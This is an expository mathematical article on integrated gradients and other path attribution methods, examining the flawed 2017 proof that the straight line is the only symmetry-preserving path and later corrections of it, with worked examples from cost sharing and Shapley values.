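# Is the straight line the only path attribution method that gives symmetric inputs equal credit?

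## Path attribution and its origin in cost sharing

Integrated gradients, introduced in Sundararajan, Taly and Yan's *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017), explains a machine-learning model's output by dividing it among the input variables. It adds up the model's gradients (the rates at which the output responds to each variable) along the straight line from a reference input to the input under study. Any other curve between the two points would also give a way to divide the output, so the choice of the straight line needs a reason. The reason given in the paper's Theorem 1 is that, of all methods that work along a path, only integrated gradients always gives equal credit to two variables that are interchangeable in the model and have equal values.

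The theorem is false as stated. Lerma and Lucas (2021), in *Symmetry-Preserving Paths in Integrated Gradients*, constructed methods that sometimes follow other paths and still give symmetric inputs equal credit. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2025), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, recovered a uniqueness result for paths that never turn back, but they also had to require that attributions not depend on a variable's units or zero point.

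### The attribution problem

Let $F$ be a function of $n$ real variables, such as the score an image classifier gives one label, with one variable per pixel. The *input* $x$ is the point to be explained. The *baseline* $x'$ is the point $x$ is compared with. It usually represents the absence of information, such as a black image for an image model or a vector of zeros for a text model. An *attribution* to variable $i$ is the amount of the change $F(x)-F(x')$ credited to that variable.

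The gradient at the input, an obvious candidate for such amounts, fails in simple cases. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan use the one-variable network $F(x)=1-\max(0,1-x)$, whose output rises from 0 at $x=0$ to 1 at $x=1$ and then stays constant. With baseline 0 and input 2, the output changes by 1, but the gradient at the input is 0, so the only variable gets no credit.

Gradients can also assign more credit than the total change in the output. *Axiomatic Attribution for Multilinear Functions* (Sun and Sundararajan, 2011) gives the example of a firm that buys a good abroad. Its spending is the product of the amount $a$, the foreign price $p$ and the exchange rate $c$. Suppose $a$ goes from 4 to 5, $p$ from 1 to 12 and $c$ from 1 to 1.5. Multiplying each change by the gradient at the final values credits 18 to the amount, 82.5 to the price and 30 to the exchange rate. These credits add up to 130.5,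 but spending rose by only 86.

### Path methods and the two formulas

A path method avoids both failures by collecting gradients all the way from the baseline to the input. A path is a continuous, piecewise smooth curve $\gamma(t)=(\gamma_1(t),\dots,\gamma_n(t))$ with $\gamma(0)=x'$ and $\gamma(1)=x$. The attribution to variable $i$ is

$$A_i^{\gamma}(x,x',F)=\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F}{\partial x_i}\big(\gamma(t)\big)\,\gamma_i'(t)\,dt .$$

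Over a very short stretch of the path, variable $i$ moves by $\gamma_i'(t)\,dt$, which changes the output by that amount times the partial derivative. The integral adds up these changes, and the total is the credit given to variable $i$.

Integrated gradients is the path method whose path is always the straight line $\gamma(t)=x'+t(x-x')$. On this line coordinate $i$ moves at the constant speed $x_i-x_i'$, which can therefore come out of the integral:

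$$\mathrm{IG}_i=\Big[\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F}{\partial x_i}\big(x'+t(x-x')\big)\,dt\Big]\cdot(x_i-x_i') .$$

In practice, a computer approximates the integral with a sum over points on the line, and Sundararajan and colleagues report that 20 to 300 gradient evaluations are enough. For the importing firm, the integrals are easy to do by hand. The amount gets $\int_0^1(1+11t)(1+0.5t)\,dt\approx 8.58$, the price gets $11\int_0^1(4+t)(1+0.5t)\,dt\approx 62.33$, and the exchange rate gets $0.5\int_0^1(4+t)(1+11t)\,dt\approx 15.08$. These add up to 86 (own calculation).

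A path method has to fix a path for *every* pair of baseline and input, so Lundstrom and Razaviyayn write the path as a function $\gamma(x,x',t)$. Nothing in the definition ties the path for one pair to the path for another, so a method may go straight between some pairs and follow a curve between others. A path is *monotone* if no coordinate ever reverses direction along it. The straight line is monotone, and so are the alternatives that Sundararajan and colleagues draw, although their formal definition does not require monotonicity.

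### How the path changes the split

The function $F=x_1x_2$ rises from 0 at the baseline $(0,0)$ to 1 at the input $(1,1)$, but changing either variable alone would leave it at 0. Along the straight line $(t,t)$, each variable receives a credit of $\int_0^1 t\,dt=\tfrac12$. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of attribution methods, uses this example.

If $x_1$ rises to 1 first and $x_2$ rises afterwards, the attribution is $(0,1)$. On the first leg $x_2$ is 0, so $\partial F/\partial x_1=x_2=0$ and $x_1$ gets no credit. On the second leg $x_1$ is 1, so $\partial F/\partial x_2=x_1=1$ and $x_2$ gets the full credit of 1. The opposite order gives $(1,0)$, and curved paths give everything in between. For example, along $(t,t^2)$ the first variable gets $\int_0^1 t^2\,dt=\tfrac13$ and the second gets $\int_0^1 t\cdot 2t\,dt=\tfrac23$ (own calculation). For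 this function, with $x_1$ on the horizontal axis, the credit to $x_1$ along a monotone path is the area under the path, and the credit to $x_2$ is the rest of the unit square.

The speed at which a point travels along the path makes no difference. Suppose the point follows the same curve on another timetable, $\tilde\gamma(t)=\gamma(s(t))$, where $s$ rises smoothly from 0 to 1. The chain rule gives $\tilde\gamma_i'(t)=\gamma_i'(s(t))\,s'(t)$, and a change of variable from $t$ to $s$ then returns the original integral:

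$$\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F}{\partial x_i}\big(\gamma(s(t))\big)\,\gamma_i'(s(t))\,s'(t)\,dt=\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F}{\partial x_i}\big(\gamma(s)\big)\,\gamma_i'(s)\,ds .$$

So $(t^2,t^2)$, which starts slowly and finishes fast, still gives $\int_0^1 t^2\cdot 2t\,dt=\tfrac12$ to each variable in the example. "Straight" therefore refers only to the set of points the path passes through, at whatever speed. The timing of one variable relative to another does matter. In $(t,t^2)$ the second variable lags behind the first, which bends the curve.

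### Properties that all path methods share

Researchers judge attribution methods by axioms, conditions a reasonable method should meet. Every path method satisfies four of these axioms when $F$ is smooth.

- *Completeness*: the attributions add up to $F(x)-F(x')$. Summing the formula over all variables gives $\int_0^1\nabla F(\gamma(t))\cdot\gamma'(t)\,dt$, which is the integral of the rate of change of $F$ along the path, and the fundamental theorem of calculus does the rest.
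- *Linearity*: the attributions for $\alpha F+\beta G$ are $\alpha$ times those for $F$ plus $\beta$ times those for $G$, because differentiation and integration are both linear.
- *Dummy*: a variable on which $F$ does not depend gets zero, because its partial derivative is zero everywhere on the path.
- *Implementation invariance*: two networks that compute the same function get the same attributions, because the formula contains only derivatives of the function and nothing about the wiring. Sundararajan and colleagues show that DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation, two methods that pass contributions backwards through a network's layers, lack this property.

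None of these arguments depends on the shape of the path. The four axioms hold for both the staircase that gave $(0,1)$ and the straight line, so they give no reason to prefer one to the other.

Sundararajan and colleagues also list an axiom called sensitivity(a): if the baseline and the input differ in only one variable, and the outputs differ, that variable must get non-zero credit. They derive it from completeness. Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn (2022) point out in *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* that the derivation works for monotone paths but can fail for others. On a monotone path, a variable with equal start and end values never changes, so it gets no credit, and the one variable that differs gets credit for the whole change in output. This can fail on a path that doubles back. For example, take $F=x_1x_2$ again, with a path from $(0,1)$ to $(1,1)$ that lowers $x_2$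 to 0, raises $x_1$ to 1 and then raises $x_2$ back to 1. All the credit goes to $x_2$, even though its start and end values are equal (own calculation).

The restriction to smooth functions matters too, because many networks compute functions that are not differentiable everywhere. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn give the example of $\max(x_1,x_2)$, whose partial derivatives do not exist at any point on the straight line from $(0,0)$ to $(1,1)$, so integrated gradients is undefined there. Lerma and Lucas proved completeness for integrated gradients under assumptions they consider suitable for the functions that common deep networks compute.

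### Sharing a cost

Economists used path methods for decades before anyone applied them to neural networks. In their problem, several agents each demand a quantity of some good, and a cost function $C$ gives the total cost of meeting the demands $q=(q_1,\dots,q_n)$. A cost-sharing method splits $C(q)$ among the agents. The cost is zero when nobody demands anything, and it never falls as demand increases.

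The idea is easiest to see when goods come in whole units, a case Moulin and Vohra (2003) study in *Characterization of additive cost sharing methods*. Demand starts at zero and grows one unit at a time until every agent's demand is met. Each agent pays the increase in cost when one of its units is added. The order of the units is the path, and a different order generally produces different bills. The dummy axiom has moral content in this setting, because it requires that an agent whose demand costs nothing to serve pays nothing, so nobody subsidises anybody else. Some familiar tariffs violate this axiom. Moulin and Vohra mention the post, which charges the same for rural and urban letters even though their costs differ.

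With continuous quantities, one classic choice is to let all demands grow in proportion from zero to their final values. This is the Aumann-Shapley rule, which goes back to work of 1974 by the game theorists Robert Aumann and Lloyd Shapley on games with a continuum of players. Samet and Tauman (1982), in *The Determination of Marginal Cost Prices under a Set of Axioms*, write the price per unit of good $i$ as

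$$P_i=\int_0^1\frac{\partial C}{\partial q_i}(tq)\,dt ,$$

the average marginal cost while production expands evenly from nothing to $q$. An agent who takes $q_i$ units pays $q_iP_i$, and this is the integrated gradients formula with the baseline at zero. The rule has had practical use. Billera, Heath and Raanan proposed it for setting telephone rates, and Cornell University adopted it for its internal telephone billing. Billera and Heath (1982), in *Allocation of Shared Costs*, then proved that exactly one allocation procedure has a certain set of four desirable properties, and Samet and Tauman credit Mirman and Tauman with the same characterization, found independently.

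Sun and Sundararajan applied these cost-sharing methods to attribution. They observe that cost sharing is attribution with a baseline of zero and a function that never decreases. In general, attribution can start from any baseline, and credit can be negative because the function may decrease. Their paper already contains the path formula and calls the straight line the Aumann-Shapley method. The 2017 paper applied that method to deep networks and credited the earlier work. It also used a theorem from Friedman's *Paths and consistency in additive cost sharing* (2004). The theorem represents additive cost-sharing methods as sums of path methods, but it relies on assumptions about costs that neural networks need not meet.

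### The Shapley value as an average over paths

Shapley's name is also attached to an older rule, which moves the variables one at a time. Choose an order, start at the baseline, and switch each variable in turn from its baseline value to its input value, crediting it with the jump in output. The *Shapley value* of a variable is its average credit over all $n!$ orders:

$$\phi_i=\frac{1}{n!}\sum_{\pi}\Big[F\big(x_{P\cup\{i\}}\big)-F\big(x_{P}\big)\Big],$$

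where $P$ is the set of variables that come before $i$ in the order $\pi$, and $x_P$ is the point at which the variables in $P$ have their input values and all others their baseline values. The cost-sharing literature calls this the Shapley-Shubik method. Each order traces a staircase along the edges of the box between $x'$ and $x$, so the Shapley value is an average of $n!$ path methods.

In the importing firm's case, the amount $a$ gets a credit of 1 if it changes first and 18 if it changes last. Its average over the six orders is 8.58, which equals its integrated gradient (own calculation). The two methods agree on every function that, like this one, is the sum of a multilinear part, in which no variable appears with a power above one, and a part that splits into separate functions of single variables. Sun and Sundararajan proved that the methods agree on no other functions.

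There is also a connection for other functions, provided the steps are small. Sprumont (2005), in *On the discrete version of the Aumann-Shapley cost-sharing method*, obtains Aumann-Shapley prices for whole-unit demands as the Shapley value of a game in which each unit is a separate player. Sun and Sundararajan describe the limit geometrically. On a fine grid over the box, random walks along the edges that always move towards the input concentrate around the straight line. For sufficiently regular functions, the average attribution over these walks tends to integrated gradients as the grid becomes finer.

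Integrated gradients and the Shapley value can differ sharply when each variable moves from baseline to input in one full step. Sundararajan and colleagues take $\min(x_1,x_2)$ with baseline $(0,0)$ and input $(1,3)$. On the straight line $x_1$ is always the smaller variable, so integrated gradients gives it all the credit. On a staircase path, whichever variable moves second gets all the credit, so the Shapley value, which averages over both orders, gives each variable $\tfrac12$. They call a preference for either answer "somewhat subjective". Their practical objections to the Shapley value are firmer. A 100-by-100 image has 10,000 variables and therefore 10,000! orders, and the staircases pass through mixtures of baseline and input that may be unlike anything in the network's training data. They also concede that the Shapley value satisfies every axiom in their Theorem 1, including equal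 credit for symmetric inputs. It falls outside the theorem only because it averages over many paths, while a path method uses a single one.

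## The 2017 theorem and the faults in its proof

Sundararajan and colleagues wanted a uniqueness theorem because they distrusted the experimental tests of attribution methods. One test randomly alters the pixels with the largest attributions and measures how far the model's score drops. But the altered images can look unnatural, and the score may drop only because the training data contained nothing like them. Another test measures how much of the attribution falls inside a box a person has drawn around the object, but the surroundings can also help a network recognise the object. They found no test that could separate errors in the attribution method from errors in the model or the effects of altering the data. They therefore relied on axioms, and chose among path methods by requiring equal credit for interchangeable variables.

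### Equal credit for symmetric variables

Two variables are *symmetric* in a function if swapping their values never changes the output. With two variables, this means that $F(x_1,x_2)=F(x_2,x_1)$ at every point. An attribution method is *symmetry-preserving* if it gives symmetric variables equal attributions whenever they have equal values in the baseline and equal values in the input. In symbols, for every function $F$ that is symmetric in variables $i$ and $j$,

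$$x_i'=x_j'\ \text{ and }\ x_i=x_j\quad\Longrightarrow\quad A_i(x,x',F)=A_j(x,x',F).$$

Sundararajan and colleagues argue that two such variables should receive the same attribution because they play exactly the same role in the network. Their example is a logistic model, which applies the function $\sigma(s)=1/(1+e^{-s})$ to the sum of its variables. With two variables, baseline $(0,0)$ and input $(1,1)$, the output rises from 0.5 to about 0.881, and integrated gradients credits each variable with half of the rise, about 0.190. A staircase that raises $x_1$ first gives $\sigma(1)-\sigma(0)\approx 0.231$ to $x_1$ and only $\sigma(2)-\sigma(1)\approx 0.150$ to $x_2$ (own calculation). A method that uses this staircase is therefore not symmetry-preserving.

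The condition on the values is necessary. For $F=x_1+x_2$ with baseline $(0,0)$ and input $(1,3)$, both partial derivatives are 1 everywhere, so every path method credits $x_1$ with 1 and $x_2$ with 3. The variables are symmetric, but $x_2$ has changed three times as much. An axiom that required equal credit here would rule out every path method, including integrated gradients (own calculation). Sundararajan and Najmi kept the condition when they restated the axiom in *The many Shapley values for model explanation* (2019).

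Integrated gradients satisfies the axiom. If two symmetric variables start equal and end equal, they stay equal along the straight line and change at the same rate. Whenever they are equal, a small increase in one changes the output exactly as much as the same small increase in the other, so their partial derivatives are equal too. The two integrals therefore have the same integrand, provided the derivatives exist along the line.

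### From many methods to one

The argument for integrated gradients has two steps. The first is Proposition 2 of the 2017 paper, which states that only path methods always satisfy completeness, linearity, dummy and implementation invariance. The second is Theorem 1: "Integrated gradients is the unique path method that is symmetry-preserving." Lundstrom and colleagues summarise the intended conclusion as that integrated gradients alone satisfies all the paper's axioms. They also show that Proposition 2 is false as stated, but this does not affect Theorem 1, which concerns only path methods.

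Sundararajan and colleagues call the straight line "canonical" for two reasons. It is the simplest path to define mathematically, and, according to their Theorem 1, it is the only path that preserves symmetry. Only the second reason would rule out other paths.

They concede in Remark 5 that averages over several paths, such as the Shapley value, can also preserve symmetry. For $F=x_1x_2$ between $(0,0)$ and $(1,1)$, the curve $(t,t^2)$ gives the attributions $(\tfrac13,\tfrac23)$, its mirror image $(t^2,t)$ gives $(\tfrac23,\tfrac13)$, and their average is $(\tfrac12,\tfrac12)$. Averaging any path between these points with its mirror image gives equal credit for any symmetric function of the two variables, because reflecting the path swaps the two credits (own calculation). Equal credit alone therefore cannot exclude curved paths, and the theorem also needs the rule that a method may use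 only one path for each baseline and input.

In the remark's example, $\min(x_1,x_2)$ with baseline $(0,0)$ and input $(1,3)$, integrated gradients and the Shapley value give different attributions. The axiom permits both, even though the function is symmetric, because the input values 1 and 3 differ. The proof of Theorem 1 fails to account for such cases.

### How the proof works

The uniqueness proof is a single paragraph in Appendix A of the paper. Given a path that is not straight, it constructs a symmetric function for which the path gives unequal credit. One such function is enough, because a symmetry-preserving method must give equal credit for every symmetric function.

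For example, suppose the path runs in straight segments from $(0,0)$ to $(1,1)$ through $(\tfrac14,\tfrac14)$, $(\tfrac58,\tfrac38)$ and $(\tfrac34,\tfrac34)$. It starts and finishes on the *diagonal*, the set of points where $x_1 = x_2$, but leaves it between $(\tfrac14,\tfrac14)$ and $(\tfrac34,\tfrac34)$ because $x_1$ at first rises faster than $x_2$ there.

1. The proof picks two coordinates $i$ and $j$ that differ at some moment $t_0$, with $\gamma_i(t_0)>\gamma_j(t_0)$. On the example path these are $x_1$ and $x_2$.
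2. It takes the longest open interval $(t_1,t_2)$ around $t_0$ in which $\gamma_i$ stays larger. At both ends of the interval the two coordinates are equal. Their common value is $a$ at the start and $b$ at the end, so in the example $a=\tfrac14$ and $b=\tfrac34$.
3. It defines a test function that is symmetric in the two variables:

$$f(x)=\begin{cases}0 & \text{if }\min(x_i,x_j)\le a,\\[2pt] (b-a)^2 & \text{if }\max(x_i,x_j)\ge b,\\[2pt] (x_i-a)(x_j-a) & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

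4. Outside the interval, $f$ is constant along the path, so neither variable gets credit there. Inside it, $f$ is the product $(x_i-a)(x_j-a)$. Sundararajan and colleagues give the integrand as $\gamma_j(t)-a$ for variable $i$ and $\gamma_i(t)-a$ for variable $j$. The second is always larger, so variable $j$ gets more credit in total, which contradicts the axiom.

On the example path, $f$ rises from 0 to $(b-a)^2=\tfrac14$. Between $(\tfrac14,\tfrac14)$ and $(\tfrac58,\tfrac38)$, each variable gets $\tfrac{3}{128}$. Between $(\tfrac58,\tfrac38)$ and $(\tfrac34,\tfrac34)$, $x_1$ gets $\tfrac{5}{128}$ and $x_2$ gets $\tfrac{21}{128}$. The totals are $\tfrac1{16}$ for $x_1$ and $\tfrac3{16}$ for $x_2$ (own calculation). $x_2$ gets more because it makes most of its move after $x_1$ has risen, and a change in one factor of a product has a greater effect when the other factor is large.

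The fourth step assumes a monotone path. If a path doubled back after $t_2$, its coordinates could return to values between $a$ and $b$, and $f$ would change again. The formal definition in the 2017 paper doesn't require paths to be monotone. Lundstrom and colleagues assume the omission was unintentional, because the 2017 paper cites Friedman's theorem for Proposition 2, and Friedman considered only monotone paths.

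### A test function with two values and a jump

Lerma and Lucas write in *Symmetry-Preserving Paths in Integrated Gradients* that this proof contains "some inconsistencies". In a footnote, they point to the region where one variable is at most $a$ and the other is at least $b$, where the first two cases in the definition of $f$ both apply but give different values. For example, if $a=\tfrac14$ and $b=\tfrac34$, one case gives $f=0$ at the point $(0,1)$ because the minimum of the two variables is 0, and the other gives $f=\tfrac14$ because their maximum is 1.

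A rule about which case takes priority would remove the ambiguity, but $f$ would still jump at other points. If $x_2$ stays at $\tfrac12$ and $x_1$ increases towards $\tfrac34$, the product in the third case approaches $\tfrac12\cdot\tfrac14=\tfrac18$, but at $x_1=\tfrac34$ the second case applies and the value is $\tfrac14$. The example path never crosses such a jump, so the proof's conclusion holds for that path.

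The conclusion fails for the staircase $(0,0)\to(1,0)\to(1,1)$. The paper's formal definition allows this path, because "smooth" there has to mean piecewise smooth. Requiring strict smoothness would exclude the staircase, but it would also exclude one of the three paths in the paper's own illustration, which is not smooth, as Lundstrom and colleagues note.

On this staircase $x_1$ is larger than $x_2$ everywhere between the endpoints, so $a=0$ and $b=1$. Suppose the first case takes priority. On the horizontal leg $x_2=0, so $f=0$ and $x_1$ gets no credit. On the vertical leg $x_1=1$, so $f$ jumps to 1 as soon as $x_2$ is above 0 and then stays constant. The derivative with respect to $x_2$ is therefore 0 on the rest of the leg, and $x_2$ gets no credit either. If the second case takes priority, the jump occurs at the corner itself, and again neither input gets credit.

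Both variables therefore get 0, although the output has risen by 1, and equal credits cannot contradict the axiom (own calculation). These zeros depend on the convention that a variable gets no credit while it stays constant, which is needed because $f$ has no derivative with respect to $x_1$ on the vertical leg. Without the convention, the attribution to $x_1$ is undefined, and there is still no contradiction.

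The jump also puts $f$ outside the class of functions for which the paper claims completeness. According to Lerma and Lucas, that claim assumes the function is continuous everywhere.

Limiting each factor separately fixes both problems. Let $c(u)$ be 0 for $u$ below $a$, $u-a$ for $u$ between $a$ and $b$, and $b-a$ for $u$ above $b$. The function $c(x_i)\,c(x_j)$ is symmetric, has one value at each point and is continuous. It equals $f$ along the whole example path. On the staircase it equals $x_1x_2$, which gives the unequal attributions $(0,1)$ and restores the contradiction (own calculation). Lundstrom and Razaviyayn give their own proof with a different continuous test function, which a small neural network could compute.

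### The missing speeds

The integrands in the fourth step omit the speeds $\gamma_i'(t)$ and $\gamma_j'(t)$, which the path formula includes. The correct comparison is between

$$\big(\gamma_j(t)-a\big)\,\gamma_i'(t)\qquad\text{and}\qquad\big(\gamma_i(t)-a\big)\,\gamma_j'(t),$$

while the proof compares only $\gamma_j(t)-a$ with $\gamma_i(t)-a$.

For example, on the curve $(t,t^2)$, $a=0$, $b=1$ and $f$ rises from 0 to 1. The integrands in the proof, which omit the speeds, give $\int_0^1 t^2\,dt=\tfrac13$ for $x_1$ and $\int_0^1 t\,dt=\tfrac12$ for $x_2$. These add up to $\tfrac56$, but completeness requires 1. With the speeds included, $x_2$ gets $\tfrac23$ and the total is 1. The integrals without speeds also depend on how fast a point moves along the curve, whereas a path attribution does not. If the point moves as $(t^2,t^4)$, which follows the same curve, the integrals are $\tfrac15$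 and $\tfrac13$ (own calculation).

Once the integrands include the speeds, the second integrand need not be larger at every moment. On the stretch of the example path from $(\tfrac14,\tfrac14)$ to $(\tfrac58,\tfrac38)$, $x_1$ is larger than $x_2$ everywhere after the starting point, yet the two variables get the same credit. If only $x_1$ increased on the next stretch, it would get all the credit for that stretch.

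The proof's conclusion about the totals still holds, at least for monotone paths and a continuous test function. For a product such as $(x_1-a)(x_2-a)$, the credit to $x_1$ is the area under the path inside the square from $(a,a)$ to $(b,b)$. A path that stays below the diagonal has less than half of the square under it, so $x_1$ gets less than $x_2$. The proof needs to compare the two whole integrals instead of comparing them moment by moment. Lerma and Lucas also omit the speeds in their version of the argument, but Lundstrom and Razaviyayn include them in what they call "an adjusted version" of the 2017 proof.

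### The endpoints

The remaining fault is that the proof calculates attributions for only one pair of points, the baseline $(0,\dots,0)$ and the input $(1,\dots,1)$, while Theorem 1 claims that the path is straight for *every* pair. No choice of test function repairs this. For a greyscale image model with a black baseline, the input $(1,\dots,1)$ is a completely white image, so the proof as written covers only the attributions for that image.

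The proof's first step is sound for this one pair. If a path from $(0,\dots,0)$ to $(1,\dots,1)$ leaves the straight line, two of its coordinates must differ at some moment, because a path whose coordinates are always equal stays on the line. The proof can begin with those two coordinates.

For other pairs of endpoints, the coordinates can differ on the straight line too. The straight line from $(0,0)$ to $(1,3)$ is $(t,3t)$, and its second coordinate is larger for every $t>0$. So a straight line can also have the property that the proof uses to identify a path as not straight.

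The construction of $f$ breaks down for the same pair. The interval in which $x_2$ is larger starts at $a=0$, but the coordinates never become equal again, so there is no value for $b$. Another symmetric function, $\min(x_1,x_2)$, does produce unequal credit, since the straight line gives $(1,0)$, but this does not contradict the axiom, which requires equal credit only when the two input values are equal. With only these two variables, no path from $(0,0)$ to $(1,3)$ can violate the axiom (own calculation).

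Lerma and Lucas identified this gap. They write that if two variables have different baseline values or different input values, "nothing forces the path to be a straight line", and they support this with explicit curved paths. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn identified the same gap four years later. A better test function cannot close it, because a test function can only reveal a violation of the axiom, and there is no violation in these cases.

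The gap is large. For a baseline and an input drawn at random from a continuous range of values, the probability that two given variables match in both is zero. In a photograph, many pairs of pixels do match exactly, because a black baseline gives every pixel the same starting value and pixels have a limited number of brightness levels. The axiom applies to those pairs when the model treats them symmetrically, but it doesn't constrain how a dark pixel and a bright pixel move relative to each other along the path from the baseline.

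A change of units alone does not reduce every case to the one in the proof. Measuring $x_2$ in units three times as large turns the input $(1,3)$ into $(1,1)$, and the repaired proof applies to the new pair of points. But it also turns $\min(x_1,x_2)$ into $\min(x_1,3x_2)$, which is not symmetric. More importantly, a path method may use unrelated paths from $(0,0)$ to $(1,1)$ and from $(0,0)$ to $(1,3)$. A result about the first path carries over to the second only if the method must give the same attributions in both sets of units. The 2017 paper does not assume this, and symmetry does not imply it. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn add it as a separate axiom.

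## What equal credit does force on a path

The 2017 theorem fails for variables that differ in the baseline or in the input. When two variables match in both, the symmetry axiom does restrict the path, and Lerma and Lucas prove how in *Symmetry-Preserving Paths in Integrated Gradients*. Their theorem concerns a single path between one baseline and one input. It assumes that the path is smooth and *strictly monotone*, which means that each coordinate either rises all the time or falls all the time, without pausing. Suppose that coordinates $i$ and $j$ of such a path start at the same value and end at the same value. Then the following two statements are equivalent:

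1. The two coordinates are equal at every moment: $\gamma_i(t)=\gamma_j(t)$ for all $t$.
2. The path gives variables $i$ and $j$ equal credit for *every* function that is symmetric in them.

"Every function" here means every function that is Lipschitz continuous and differentiable at almost every point of the path. Lipschitz continuous means that the function's output never changes by more than a fixed multiple of the distance moved. The differentiability requirement excludes $\max(x_1,x_2)$ when the path runs along the diagonal.

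### Coordinates that stay together

The first statement implies the second by the same argument used to show that integrated gradients preserves symmetry. When two symmetric variables are equal, their partial derivatives are equal too. Lerma and Lucas use this fact without proving it. *Guided Integrated Gradients* (2021), a paper that proposes choosing the path to suit the model, proves it in an appendix from the definition of the derivative. The proof uses the equality $F(c+h,c)=F(c,c+h)$, which means that a small step $h$ in either variable changes the output by the same amount.

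If two coordinates are equal all along the path, they also change at the same rate, so they get equal credit. This half of the theorem doesn't require the path to be monotonic, so it holds even for a path that runs back and forth along the diagonal.

### Coordinates that separate

For the other half, suppose that the coordinates differ at some moment, with $\gamma_i$ the larger. As in the 2017 proof, let $(t_1,t_2)$ be the longest interval around that moment in which $\gamma_i$ stays larger, and let $a$ and $b$ be the common values of the two coordinates at its start and end. Assume that both coordinates increase. (If they decrease, change the sign of both variables first.)

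The proof now needs a symmetric function for which the credits differ. The following one works (own correction of the published proof):

$$F(x)=g(x_i)\,g(x_j),\qquad g(s)=\min\big(\max(s-a,\,0),\;b-a\big).$$

This is the capped product that repaired the test function of the 2017 proof.

Before $t_1$ both coordinates are below $a$, so $F$ is 0. After $t_2$ both are above $b$, so $F$ is constant at $(b-a)^2$. Neither variable gets any credit at those times. During the interval both coordinates lie between $a$ and $b$, where $F=(x_i-a)(x_j-a)$, and the credits are

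$$A_i=\int_{t_1}^{t_2}(\gamma_j-a)\,\gamma_i'\,dt,\qquad A_j=\int_{t_1}^{t_2}(\gamma_i-a)\,\gamma_j'\,dt .$$

Both can be compared with the number $\tfrac12(b-a)^2$. Replacing $\gamma_j$ by the larger $\gamma_i$ in the first integral makes it bigger, and replacing $\gamma_i$ by the smaller $\gamma_j$ in the second makes it smaller:

$$A_i<\int_{t_1}^{t_2}(\gamma_i-a)\,\gamma_i'\,dt=\tfrac12(b-a)^2=\int_{t_1}^{t_2}(\gamma_j-a)\,\gamma_j'\,dt<A_j .$$

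The credits are therefore unequal, which completes the proof. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn use the same chain of inequalities in their 2025 paper, for variables that go from 0 to 1. Their test function caps the product $x_ix_j$ as a whole, which is enough for those endpoints because the coordinates are never negative. Capping each factor separately works for any starting point.

The test function that Lerma and Lucas print has the same general form, but it contains two slips. Writing $u$ and $v$ for the times called $t_1$ and $t_2$ above, they set

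$$g(x)=\begin{cases}0 & \text{if } x<u,\\ x-u & \text{if } u\le x\le v,\\ v & \text{if } x>v,\end{cases}$$

so they compare a coordinate with a time. On a path from $(10,10)$ to $(20,20)$ such as $(10+10t,\;10+10t^2)$, the coordinates separate at time 0 and meet again at time 1, which gives $u=0$ and $v=1$. Every coordinate on this path is at least 10, so $g$ equals 1 throughout, the test function is constant and both variables get no credit. The contradiction that the proof needs never arises (own calculation).

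The other slip is that $g$ jumps from $v-u$ to $v$ as $x$ passes $v$. With $u=\tfrac14$ and $v=\tfrac34$, it jumps from $\tfrac12$ to $\tfrac34$. A function with a jump is not Lipschitz continuous, so this $g$ falls outside the class the theorem covers. Neither slip affects the truth of the theorem, because the corrected $g$ has neither fault. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn also used times as thresholds in a June 2023 preprint, but replaced them with coordinate values in the published version.

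$g$ has caps because a path can cross the diagonal. The curve $(t,\,3t^2-2t^3)$ runs from $(0,0)$ to $(1,1)$, staying below the diagonal until $(\tfrac12,\tfrac12)$ and above it afterwards. For the plain product $x_1x_2$, the credit to $x_1$ is $\int_0^1(3t^2-2t^3)\,dt=\tfrac12$, and $x_2$ gets the other half. The credit is equal even though the path is curved, because the extra credit $x_2$ gets in the first half of the path is cancelled by the extra credit $x_1$ gets in the second.

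The capped product with $a=0$ and $b=\tfrac12$ isolates the first half of the path, because it stops changing once the path reaches $(\tfrac12,\tfrac12)$. Out of a total credit of $\tfrac14$, $x_1$ gets $\int_0^{1/2}(3t^2-2t^3)\,dt=\tfrac{3}{32}$ and $x_2$ gets the remaining $\tfrac{5}{32}$ (own calculation).

So a curved path can give symmetric inputs equal credit for one symmetric function but not for another. *Guided Integrated Gradients* argues that the straight line gives equal credit for every symmetric function, but that other paths may also do so for a given function. Lerma and Lucas's theorem doesn't rule that out, because its second statement is about all symmetric functions at once.

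### The size of the difference

For a function of two variables, the difference between the credits has a simple geometric form (own calculation). Let $F$ be symmetric with continuous second derivatives, and let the path be monotone from $(p,p)$ to $(q,q)$, with $p<q$. The difference is a single integral along the path,

$$A_1-A_2=\int_\gamma\frac{\partial F}{\partial x_1}\,dx_1-\frac{\partial F}{\partial x_2}\,dx_2 .$$

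Along the diagonal the same integral is 0. Going out along the path and returning along the diagonal therefore gives the same total as the path alone, and this round trip encloses the region between the two. Green's theorem converts an integral around a closed curve into an integral over the region inside. Here it gives

$$A_1-A_2=2\left(\iint_{U}\frac{\partial^2F}{\partial x_1\partial x_2}\,dx_1\,dx_2-\iint_{L}\frac{\partial^2F}{\partial x_1\partial x_2}\,dx_1\,dx_2\right),$$

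where $U$ is the part of the region above the diagonal ($x_2>x_1$) and $L$ is the part below it ($x_1>x_2$). The signs differ because the round trip runs clockwise around $U$ and anticlockwise around $L$.

The curve $(t,t^2)$ and the function $x_1x_2$ provide a check on the formula. The mixed derivative is 1 everywhere, so the integrals are areas. The whole curve lies below the diagonal, and the area between them is $\tfrac12-\tfrac13=\tfrac16$. The formula gives $A_1-A_2=-\tfrac13$, and completeness gives $A_1+A_2=1$. The credits are therefore $\tfrac13$ and $\tfrac23$, which match the earlier values from direct integration.

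The mixed derivative measures how much an increase in one variable strengthens the effect of the other. It is positive for a product, so the variable that lags behind gets more credit. In the logistic model $\sigma(x_1+x_2)$, the curve flattens as the sum grows above 0. The mixed derivative is therefore negative there, and the variable that moves first gets more credit. On the staircase from $(0,0)$ to $(1,1)$ that raises $x_1$ first, $L$ is the whole triangle below the diagonal. The mixed derivative integrates to about $-0.0407$ over this triangle, so $x_1$ should get about 0.081 more than $x_2$. The credits calculated earlier, 0.231 and 0.150, differ by that amount.

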